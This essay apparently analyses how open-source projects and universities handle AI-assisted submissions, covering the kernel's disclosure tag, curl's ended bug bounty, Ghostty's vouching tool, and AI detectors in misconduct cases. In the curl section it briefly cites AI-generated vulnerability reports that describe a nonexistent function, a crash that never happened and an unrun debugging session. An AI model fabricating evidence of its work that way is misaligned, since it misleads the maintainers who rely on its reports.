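It was also unclear how much AI use developers should disclose. In November 2025, before the rule existed, Layton volunteered that Claude Code had produced the first version of one of his patches, but he was unsure whether he needed to attribute it. *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025) quotes the exchange, in which the developer NeilBrown thought that someone who fully understood a change and could defend it did not need to attribute it. Corbet pointed them to the draft policy, and Layton guessed that his patch fell under its exemption for menial tasks.

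People who do not know the rule only need to be told about it. Pinchart suggested publicising it more and writing the page so that coding agents would add the tag themselves. One reminder may be enough for agents too. In Yang and colleagues' test, it nearly always was for two of the four agents. The kernel's page now links to the guidelines on generated content and instructs AI assistants that fix bugs to add the tag.

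However, Corbet's experience does not show how much of the problem is ignorance, because he knows about the contributors who admitted using AI when he asked, but could not have distinguished those who convincingly denied it from those who had written their patches by hand.

Others know the rule but see no point in it, including some maintainers who are supposed to apply it. Kicinski deleted the tags, Lever ignored them, and Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) did not care what tools a developer used as long as the patch met his review criteria. Contributors have little reason to keep adding tags if maintainers delete them.

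To persuade these people, the tag has to be useful to reviewers and take contributors almost no effort; more reminders will not work. Removing the product names dealt with Kicinski's and Brauner's complaint about advertising. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, showed that an agent can easily learn to write a fuller tag, such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would give Hildenbrand much of what he wanted without any extra typing by the contributor.

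The systemd developers once had a stricter rule, but lechynte says they dropped it as pointless. The *AGENTS.md* file in systemd 260.1, which gives instructions to coding agents, said that anyone using AI code generation tools "must disclose" this in commit messages, for example by crediting Claude as a co-developer.

If 95 patches in 100 carried a label recording only that someone had used AI, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from it about which patches needed more attention. Widespread use is a much weaker argument against Hildenbrand's version, which would record how people used AI and so would still separate a translated commit message from a generated driver.

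Some contributors deliberately hide their AI use. Vlastimil Babka, another memory-management developer, wrote that they can deny it, and that there is "no definite proof" even when a patch has many signs of an LLM. He thought this had probably happened in memory management already. Babka wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to whatever they perceived as slop, without fear of the consequences. Pinchart wanted to keep disclosure, but agreed that maintainers need a clear message that the community will support them when they push back.

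Stoakes lacked that support when he told someone who was submitting slop, on what he considered overwhelming evidence, that they would have to rebuild the trust they had lost. Other developers disagreed with him, which led to what he called "a very long and draining discussion". He expects that newcomers will eventually start with no trust and have to earn it. Honest beginners would then face more suspicion because other people had concealed their use of AI.

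Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, compared the tag to a tax return. He argued that some people lie on their returns, but that is no reason to stop asking for them, and that Al Capone was eventually convicted under the law against tax evasion. Koolstra replied that the example supported the critics, who were objecting to rules with no consequences. The comparison is also weak because tax authorities can check a return against bank records and employers' reports, while maintainers have nothing to check a missing tag against.

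Maintainers can still act on what they see in the patch. Hildenbrand thought that enforcing disclosure was impossible but that it was "still easy to catch people using AI irresponsibly", and that these were the people maintainers cared about. This is a sound answer for a project that wants to save its reviewers' time. But irresponsible use will become harder to catch as the tools improve.

How maintainers treat late admissions can also affect whether contributors are honest. The contributors Corbet asked could apologise and carry on. *LLM contribution policy for Linebender projects*, which covers a group of graphics projects, instead warns that reviewers "will not be happy" with someone who admits using an LLM only after prodding. This warning gives contributors a reason to disclose early, but it also gives those who didn't a reason to deny it when asked.

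### Whether honest labelling brings rougher review

Babka also objected that an unenforceable rule penalises people who disclose, "so obviously they won't". Labelled patches do get different treatment. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of a patch a tool generated. Kozlowski admitted that seeing the tag on a reasonable contribution made him suspicious and caused "unnecessary prejudice".

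Pinchart thought the prejudice might be necessary. He had heard experienced developers say that they did whatever a reviewer asked, without really trying to understand it, to get their code merged. He thought reviewers were right to be wary when such developers use LLMs.

Whether the tag should worry a reviewer depends on who adds it. Suppose maintainers receive 300 patches written by hand, 15 of them careless, and 100 written with AI, 40 of them careless. Suppose also that careful AI users add the tag half the time.

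| How often careless AI users add the tag | Careless patches among those with the tag | Careless patches among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% |

Pinchart is right to be wary if careless users add the tag as readily as careful ones. If careless users rarely add it, a tagged patch is no more likely to be careless than an untagged one, and the extra scrutiny falls on the wrong people. Kozlowski believed that slop never carries the tag, but that is too strong. Stoakes had pushed back on a labelled series that appeared to be wholly generated, and he reported that many contributors in memory management label their work. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those labelled patches were careless.

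No one appears to have measured whether labelled kernel patches fare worse than comparable unlabelled ones. The closest evidence is Kraishan's finding that commits crediting AI drew more questions, though not in a harsher tone. The question can't be settled from the kernel's commit history, because it contains only accepted patches and some of the unlabelled ones are undeclared AI work. A fairer test would give reviewers the same patches with the tag added or removed at random.

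Pinchart (2026) gave two reasons why contributors might disclose their AI use even if doing so brought a penalty in review. If maintainers have told them to declare it and they hide it, they risk losing the maintainers' trust, and their patches may then be held to a higher standard or rejected. He also joked that, given the large gains LLM supporters boast of, "a small penalty during review can't be that bad".

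The joke gets the incentives wrong. Suppose AI saves a contributor 4 hours on a patch and the label adds 1 hour of extra questions. Contributors who disclose their AI use still save 3 hours over writing by hand, so the penalty will not drive them away from AI. But they would save all 4 hours if they said nothing. However much time AI saves, concealing its use avoids the extra hour, and only a dislike of lying or the fear of losing trust discourages concealment. Pinchart's first reason is therefore the better one, especially for regular contributors, who have more trust to lose.

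Disclosure can also prevent arguments between maintainers and contributors. Stoakes said that a tag lets a maintainer bring up LLM use with little risk, whereas without one the contributor may take any mention of it as an accusation. Maintainers could further reduce the penalty for disclosing by adjusting their scrutiny to what the contributor used AI for, so that someone who used it only to translate a commit message faced no extra questions. But that would also reward a contributor who generated the whole patch and claimed to have used AI only for translation, and maintainers could not check that claim any better than they can check a missing tag.

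## curl and Ghostty: limiting submissions instead of tools

The kernel's maintainers cannot check what contributors tell them about their AI use. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over networks, and Ghostty, a terminal emulator, adopted measures that don't depend on knowing whether someone used AI. They changed what people gain from a submission, how many they may send, and who may send one.

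### How curl's bounty worked

From April 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws in it and reported them privately through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that three or four reports came in each week in late 2025. A team of seven maintainers usually replied within an hour, then spent hours to several days working out whether the flaw was real. If it was, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and prepared a fix.

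The programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did from 2025 (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). Stenberg blamed an explosion of "AI slop", but said that reports which were not obviously slop had also got worse. After six years, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports. The maintainers had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, classed 104 as ordinary bugs and marked 11 as AI slop. The other 327 were wrong in other ways, so even a perfect AI filter would have removed few of the bad reports up to then.

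The reward made weak reports worth sending. Suppose someone can generate a plausible report in 10 minutes, and one in 100 earns the average payment. The sender then makes an average of $11.50 per report, or $69 an hour. If the maintainers spend 2 hours on each of the other 99 reports, they lose 198 hours for every flaw they pay for.

Stenberg announced the end of the bounty on 26 January 2026, and it closed five days later. He told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that he hoped to remove some of the incentive for bad reports. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time, but it did not ban AI tools. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to the interview as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

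Without payment, people who reported bugs could still hope for credit. In February 2026 a reporter appealed against curl's refusal to give a bug a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The organisation that oversees the catalogue asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project in June.

### What happened to the reports

At first, the measure seemed to have worked. In late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the "inflow tsunami has dried out substantially". But he had moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and wondered whether senders had not found the new address. From 1 March, curl accepted reports on HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

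| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, with the bounty | 3–4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | Far fewer | No figure |
| April 2026, on HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | No figure |
| One week in November 2026 | 8 | None |

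The flood of reports therefore returned without the bounty, and the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April almost all of them involved AI and most were of very high quality. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. curl's bounty cannot explain the trend in those projects, so better tools probably account for much of the recovery in quality. The end of the bounty may have helped to drive away careless reporters, but the platform changed twice and the tools improved within the same few months, so nobody can separate these effects using curl's figures alone.

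Better reports also made more work for the maintainers. If 3.5 reports arrive a week and 5% are valid, the maintainers find a real vulnerability about every six weeks and turn down 3.3 reports a week. If 7 arrive and 15% are valid, they find one a week and turn down 6. Many of those 6 describe real bugs that still need fixing, even though they aren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. In May he described pressure he had never experienced before and said his wife had raised concerns about his working hours (quoted in *The pressure*, Willison, 2026).

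People opposed to AI advised Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replied that he could not do so in good faith (*ignore the slop*, 2026), because a real flaw endangers users however someone found it. In a September case that supports his view, an Anthropic employee using the company's AI-based scanner reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time. A contribution ban that covered reports would have prohibited the employee from submitting this one.

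Instead, the maintainers limited the number of reports. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) ignored one that arrived by private email, and thought the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports had hardly slowed at other projects where he sat on the security teams. So the pause gave curl's maintainers a rest, but there is no sign that people stopped looking for flaws, and a serious flaw found on 2 July would have waited a month.

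Since 26 October, people have had to use curl's public issue tracker to report less serious flaws. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell into that class. He concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work.

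### Proof that a defect is real

In a guide for people who report flaws, Stenberg asks for a reproducer (a script or small program that triggers the problem), but curl's maintainers do not insist on one. Django, a web framework, requires reporters to verify that a problem can be reproduced, and its maintainers close unverified AI output without replying, according to Shigeoka's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

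Such a requirement targets fabrication directly. One AI-generated report in Stenberg's slides described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and a debugging session that nobody ran. A maintainer who runs a reproducer and sees no crash can close the report without determining whether AI wrote it.

Producing a reproducer used to take reporters a lot of work, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two", so it is a much weaker sign of effort. It is still useful because it provides evidence about the program, whereas an attestation requires trusting the person who makes it.

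But a reproducer doesn't show whether a defect matters. In May 2026 curl's maintainers received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work they accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that curl's documentation already described the behaviour in the other three. Stenberg also complains about reports of real faults triggered by combinations of options nobody is likely to use. Strictly requiring a reproducer could also block honest reports, since someone who saw curl crash once may be unable to make it crash again.

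For code, automated tests do a similar job. curl's maintainers don't spend time on a pull request until it has passed all of the project's roughly 200 test jobs. Li and colleagues propose that contributors to quantum software supply reproducible evidence with their changes. Tests are less useful for checking design. tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, received AI-generated pull requests that passed its tests but ignored how the software was organised.

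### How Ghostty's vouching works

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, uses AI heavily, as do most of its maintainers. He introduced an AI disclosure rule in August 2025. In January 2026, he wrote that careless use of agents had multiplied bad contributions by ten or more (mitchellh, 2026). From then on, outsiders could use AI only for issues the maintainers had already accepted. The maintainers would close other AI-generated pull requests at once and ban people who sent bad ones. Ghostty's *AI Policy* exempts the maintainers because "they've proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment".

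That policy still required maintainers to decide what came from AI. In February Hashimoto added a control that does not. It uses Vouch, a tool he had written for the purpose, and worked as follows:

1. A newcomer opened a discussion asking for permission to contribute, "in your own words, not written by AI".
2. A maintainer who was satisfied replied with the word "vouch", and the tool added the newcomer's name to a text file in the repository.
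3. Whenever someone opened a pull request, the tool looked for their name in the file. It let maintainers and vouched contributors through, and closed everyone else's requests automatically.
4. If someone behaved badly, a maintainer could "denounce" them, which marked their name in the file and blocked them.

*Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) lets each project decide whom to vouch for and what the consequences are. A project can also import other projects' lists, so that people trusted in those projects are automatically trusted in its own.

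Nobody can check the attestation in the first step, since a newcomer could have a model write the request. But the rest of the procedure does not depend on it. Someone who lies to get in can still lose their place for sending bad work, which maintainers can see.

Vouching also raises the penalty *F* for strangers above its level in the earlier model. They must persuade a maintainer before they can contribute, so they cannot replace a lost account in a few minutes. The chance of catching an offence is high because maintainers impose the penalty for poor work rather than hidden AI use.

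### Closing pull requests

tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, chose a blunter measure. In January 2026 he announced that the project would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. He pointed out that tldraw already accepted code written with AI, and thought that people who discussed how to recognise such code had missed the point, as Ruiz (2026) wrote in *Stay away from my trash!*.

Ruiz had caused some of these submissions himself. He used an AI command to turn passing observations into rough issues. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that outsiders fed these issues to their own agents and sent back code they could not explain. Ruiz could have run an agent on the same issues himself, so the outsiders' code saved him no work. Bug reports and discussions stayed open because outsiders could still tell him things he did not know.

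Other projects followed. The maintainers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began closing uninvited pull requests without review. In June, Ladybird, a browser engine with more than 1,200 contributors, restricted all code changes to its maintainers. Its founder, Andreas Kling, argued, much as LLVM's maintainers had, that a substantial patch is no longer a sign of effort or good faith.

GitHub built such controls into its site during 2026. Chiang lists them by date:

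- February: maintainers can turn pull requests off, or allow them only from collaborators, the people who can change the code directly.
- June: they can limit how many pull requests anyone else may have open at once, with exceptions for people they trust. They can also restrict issues to collaborators.
- October: they can exempt accounts above a chosen age, or people with enough accepted pull requests in the project.

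A limit on open pull requests is the gentlest of these. In October, curl's maintainers limited each person to two, whether or not they use AI, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Someone whose agent could produce 20 changes in an afternoon must now wait for a decision on one of the first two before sending a third. The limit does not affect a beginner with a single patch. It does not help when many people submit, because 50 newcomers can still open 100 pull requests between them.

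### What a gate saves

Suppose a project receives 200 submissions, 5% of them are valid, and each takes 30 minutes to review. Suppose also that a gate keeps out 80% of the invalid submissions and 20% of the valid ones.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid submissions | 190 | 38 |
| Valid submissions | 10 | 8 |
| Review time | 100 hours | 23 hours |
| Valid share | 5% | 17% |
| Review time per valid submission | 10 hours | 2.9 hours |

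The gate saves the maintainers 77 hours but loses two valid submissions, so it is worthwhile if a lost submission is worth less than 38.5 hours of their time. Most small fixes are probably worth less than that, while a report of a serious security flaw is probably worth more. The calculation doesn't depend on how many submissions involved AI or whether anyone told the truth about it.

Running the gate may also take time. If maintainers spent 5 minutes on a vouch request from each of the 200 people, they would use nearly 17 of the 77 hours.

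As submissions improve, the same gate loses more valid ones for each hour it saves. If 15% are valid, as with curl's reports in April, it saves 71 hours but loses six valid submissions, or one for every 12 hours saved. This supports the curl maintainers' decision to pause reports for a month and open most of them to public help, instead of admitting only people they knew.

### What gates cost newcomers

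A gate based on identity wrongly blocks newcomers more often than people the maintainers know. Suppose six of the ten valid submissions come from known contributors and four from newcomers. If the gate wrongly blocks two, both will be from newcomers, so half of the newcomers with valid work will be shut out.

The maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking program, accept pull requests only from long-term contributors who know the code, and close newcomers' requests without review. Someone who had contributed for a year replied to the announcement, *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, to ask whether they could still contribute. A project with such a rule can no longer take a chance on newcomers, which Zig's ban is meant to let its maintainers do.

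After Codex closed its pull requests, several outsiders instead sent proposals with a sample implementation in their own copy of the code. That suits people who already write well and know the project. Restricting issues to collaborators would block these proposals too. Chiang worries about that setting most, because people who do not program use issues to report problems.

Vouching favours people with connections, and shared lists can increase that advantage. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer describes a site that collects the lists and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically by score. Someone vouched for by one famous project could then enter many others without asking, while an equally able programmer from an obscure project would start from nothing.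 A mistaken denunciation could also harm someone's standing in just as many projects.

Some before-and-after evidence comes from curl, which kept pull requests open. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week* for 21 November, reports that by late November 2026 curl had merged code from more than 200 people, more than in any previous year, and that five newcomers had ten or more commits each. He believes many of them had help from AI, and he spends more time reviewing as a result. The limit of two open pull requests came too late in the year to explain the rise, but the limit evidently did not end it.

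The figures for Ghostty are less informative. Ghostty's *1.4.0* (2026) credits 172 contributors with 2,889 commits over the seven months to October, all after vouching began. So the project did not run out of contributors, but these figures don't show how many potential contributors vouching deterred or excluded. To find out, Ghostty would have to compare the number of first-time authors before and after February, and learn what happened to the people whose pull requests the tool closed.

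### Trusted accounts

None of these gates stops a person who has already passed through them. In 2024, someone who had gained the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, used that trust to plant a backdoor in its releases. Vouching would have let this person through because their earlier contributions had earned them a good reputation.

Kling had such attacks in mind when he closed Ladybird's pull requests. Strangers can no longer earn trust there in the usual way, by submitting one helpful patch after another. But Ladybird will still need new maintainers occasionally, and will have to judge them on something else. Chiang argues that excluding outsiders reduces the volume of submissions but doesn't solve the problem of trust, and that projects need more reviewers and tighter control over what each account may do. Sharing vouch lists could even make an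 attack easier, since an attacker would only have to gain the trust of the least careful project whose list the others import.

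## Universities: from detectors to supervised assessment

Ghostty's maintainers can close a stranger's pull request without deciding whether AI wrote it. A university can't reject an enrolled student's essay that way, and if it penalises the student for using AI, it needs a finding that will survive an appeal. But unlike an open-source project, it can put everyone in a room and watch them work. Many universities first tried to detect AI use in finished essays, and some have since switched to supervision.

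### What a misconduct panel has to establish

Universities in Britain and Australia commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning a panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke a rule. Some American universities require clear and convincing evidence. Under either standard, the panel must establish that the student used AI and that the assignment's rules forbade that use.

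A detector score doesn't show whether a student broke the rules, and it is often unclear what it shows about AI use. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks how an instructor should interpret the result "98% AI-generated". It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. If a student wrote an essay and then had a chatbot smooth every sentence, that share might be 98% even though the course allowed help with language. Schnell also distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like, which is all a detector can do, from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions, which is close to what a misconduct panel needs.

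Plagiarism software gives a panel better evidence than an AI detector does, because it finds the earlier text and anyone can compare it with the student's work. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors cannot cite evidence that people can check. An accused student therefore has nothing specific to rebut. Drafts, revision history and references to articles that don't exist are more useful to a panel than a detector's result, because both sides can examine them.

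### A blind test at Reading

Experienced markers are no substitute for such evidence. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 exam scripts written entirely by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The scripts went into five undergraduate modules alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took these exams at home, writing either four short answers or one 1,500-word essay. The markers did not know about the test, although nearly all knew that students might use AI.

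Markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI-written scripts for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only 2 of the 4 cases. The undetected scripts scored about five percentage points higher on average than the real students' work, which is half the width of a degree class. The exception was the only final-year module, where the AI scripts usually scored lower, but that module had only three AI scripts.

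The researchers barely edited the AI's answers, so they thought real cheating would be even harder to notice. GPT-4 is long out of date. The university's exam systems had no built-in AI detector, though some markers ran suspicious answers through online detectors. The test also doesn't show how often markers suspect innocent students, because nobody knew which of the real students had used AI.

In a later experiment, reported in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American public policy programme judged essays, about half of which a commercial detector had classified as AI-written. Their judgements matched the detector's for 67.8% of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, and for 70.4% of those they thought more likely human. Those figures imply that the officers suspected roughly a third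 of the essays the detector had classified as human. If only 20% of essays had been AI-written, about two thirds of the officers' suspicions would have been wrong.

### How often detectors flag innocent writers

The best-known evidence against detectors also dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. As Schnell recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

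Commercial detectors have done much better in recent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, such as news articles, novels and résumés. They set each detector's cut-off to suit these same passages, which makes the results look better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on passages by established bloggers, scientists and fiction writers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three on research abstracts.

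| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres (Jabarian and Imas) | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| 495 passages by established writers (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human-written passages can still make mistakes on others. If its true false positive rate were 0.6%, it would produce a result that clean about one time in twenty. At a 0.6% rate, a university that screened 8,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 48.

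None of these tests used student essays. Isley and colleagues came closer by running GPTZero on nearly 7,500 real applications from 2020 to 2025. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. This is reassuring for non-native writers, but it covers only one detector, one programme and essays of 250 to 500 words. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reported that its detector made significantly more errors on non-native writing only in texts under 300 words.

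A university can still pick a bad detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free, public detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Some detectors also gave different results after a human editor had improved the English. One flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions, while another flagged 17% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions. The writer and the argument were the same in both versions, so these detectors were responding to style.

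Commercial detectors have more trouble with text that a person wrote and AI then polished. When Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of abstracts from 2013–2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The model rewrote the abstracts fairly freely, so correcting grammar alone might trigger fewer flags. Even so, a student whose course allows AI for language but not for content could easily receive a high detector score without breaking the rule.

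After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program meant to defeat detectors, fewer than 4% were still flagged. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had tried a different humanizer and found that the detector Pangram still missed very little, so the result depends on which humanizer and detector are used. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing can be riskier for a student than deliberate evasion, and that a university should never treat a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct.

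### What happens to 80 innocent students

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and 20% involve forbidden AI use. Its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 1,600 of the 2,000 guilty students and 80 of the 8,000 innocent ones. The picture gets worse if fewer students cheat or the detector errs more often:

| Essays with forbidden AI use | False positive rate | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
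|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 20% | 4% | 1,600 | 320 | 17% |
| 5% | 4% | 400 | 380 | 49% |

A university can't easily find out how much of its students' work breaks its rules on AI. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of the Australian work it checked between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, and that 10% was more than 80% AI-written. Neither figure is the share that broke a rule, since many courses allow AI.

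In the first row, 95% of the flagged students are guilty. A panel that applied the balance of probabilities and looked only at the score could convict all 1,680 and believe it had met the standard each time. It could not tell the 80 innocent students from the rest, because the same 95% applies to every flagged student.

Philosophers of law have argued about a similar case since 1977, when L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, yet few people think the organisers should be able to sue one at random, since the same evidence applies to those who bought a ticket. A detector score is better evidence because it at least depends on the student's own essay. But the panel still needs evidence that distinguishes a guilty student from an innocent one whose writing style triggers the detector.

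A second flag may not confirm the first, because the same feature of a student's writing can cause both. An honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one flag if each essay carries an independent 1% risk (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If 1,000 of the 8,000 innocent students write in a way that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time, they account for 50 of the 80 false accusations, and the same students will tend to be accused again.

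Interviews would help more. Suppose two members of staff interview every flagged student about the essay for half an hour, and that 90% of innocent students but only 20% of guilty ones explain it convincingly. The panel would then wrongly convict 8 students instead of 80 and rightly convict 1,280. It would also clear 320 guilty students, and the interviews would take 1,680 hours of staff time. Most of the protection for innocent students comes from the interview, so the university may need the detector only to decide whom to interview.

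### Mass accusations at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that the broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation (Y94, *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software*, 2025).

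NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* says that students had to prove their innocence, while the university's case depended on a single report from Turnitin's detector. Turnitin had warned universities not to penalise students on that basis alone. The university accused Madeleine, a nursing student, during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. It took six months to clear her (RNZ, 2025), and for part of that time her transcript read "results withheld".

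The dismissals don't show how many of the accused were innocent. Panels may have dismissed cases against guilty students for lack of evidence. And if students had to prove that they had not used AI, some innocent students probably couldn't, since few people keep a record of how they wrote an essay. A university that puts the burden of proof on students will uphold more cases, which will make its detector look more accurate than it is.

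The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. The University of Melbourne still used one, and a student there told the student union, UMSU, about a hearing that lasted around five minutes. The panel asked why the student's writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, and said that it, like the student, knew how unreliable the technology was. It dropped the case a week later. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that another student took Murdoch University to court in 2025 over what he says is a false accusation.

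### Changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that universities have mostly responded to AI with instructions. They call such changes discursive, meaning that a lecturer tells students what they may do, and the instructions work only if students understand and obey them. A typical example is a "traffic light" label on each assignment, with red for no AI and green for free use. Corbin and colleagues write that these labels create an "enforcement illusion" because, unlike real traffic lights, they have no cameras or police to enforce them.

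They want universities to make structural changes instead, redesigning tasks so that the assessment works whether or not students follow a rule. A lecturer might assess the stages of a project instead of only the final report, or have students build on earlier work in front of a teacher. Contribution bans and disclosure rules are discursive, meaning that they depend on people choosing to follow them. Ghostty's vouching and curl's limit of two open pull requests are structural, because they restrict even contributors who do not intend to cooperate.

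Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, accepts the distinction but thinks the argument goes too far. Carrigan writes that most students want to learn and follow the rules, so stating the rules clearly is useful. Clear rules also let teachers and students talk openly about AI and give misconduct panels something definite to apply. Servo's contributors made much the same argument for a ban they couldn't enforce.

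Both sides have a point, but a university can rely on goodwill less than Servo can. A degree certifies to employers and patients that its holder can do certain things. If 60 students in 100 obey the rule and 40 have a chatbot write their essays, the rule has helped the 60 to learn, but nobody can tell from the certificate which group a graduate belonged to.

The University of Sydney has built its whole system on the distinction. According to the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, every assessment is either secure or open:

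- Secure assessments take place in person, under supervision, and check what a student can do. The examiner decides whether to allow AI.
- Open assessments are unsupervised and exist to help students learn, with AI where it is relevant.

According to slides from the University of Sydney, lecturers are "not permitted" to restrict or forbid AI in open assessments. This stops staff from making rules they cannot enforce. The maintainers of attrs reasoned similarly when they decided not to police how people write pull requests, but they had no equivalent of supervised assessment to fall back on.

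Corbin and colleagues approve of the scheme but caution, in a passage Carrigan quotes, that calling an assessment "open" does not by itself improve it. If a lecturer allows AI in the old essay and keeps its weight in the final grade the same, using AI no longer breaks a rule, but the grade is still weak evidence of what the student can do.

Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has moved in the same direction. Its *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) described reliable detection as "almost impossible". *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), also from TEQSA, offers universities three options: allow AI within set limits, design tasks in which using AI doesn't change what students have to demonstrate, or supervise the assessment. TEQSA warns that in most cases, allowing any AI use effectively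 allows students to use it for the whole task.

The guidance then compares ways to organise supervision. A university can require students to pass at least one secure task in every subject. This is quick to introduce, but it depends on dozens of lecturers each running a secure test. Or it can plan a few secure assessments across the whole degree. This should require fewer secure assessments in the long run, but it takes a lot of coordination, and TEQSA knows of few successful examples in degrees where students choose their own subjects. Universities may also combine the two approaches.

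The agreement between these sources is weaker support than it looks. Dawson and Liu helped write the 2025 guidance, as the reference list of *On Keeping Up with AI* shows, and Liu also co-wrote the 2023 account of Sydney's approach that *Talk is cheap* discusses. None of the three sources presents evidence that students under the new system learn more or cheat less.

Open-source projects could copy only part of the universities' move to supervised assessment. A maintainer can question a contributor, but can't supervise someone writing code at home on another continent. A supervised test also directly measures what a student can do alone, which is what a university wants to know. QEMU's developers instead wanted to know where a piece of code came from, and watching its author solve a different problem would not have told them.

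### Honour codes

Some American universities have relied for generations on students to police themselves. Under a traditional honour code, students sit exams without a supervisor, pledge not to cheat, and report classmates who do. A student committee hears the cases.

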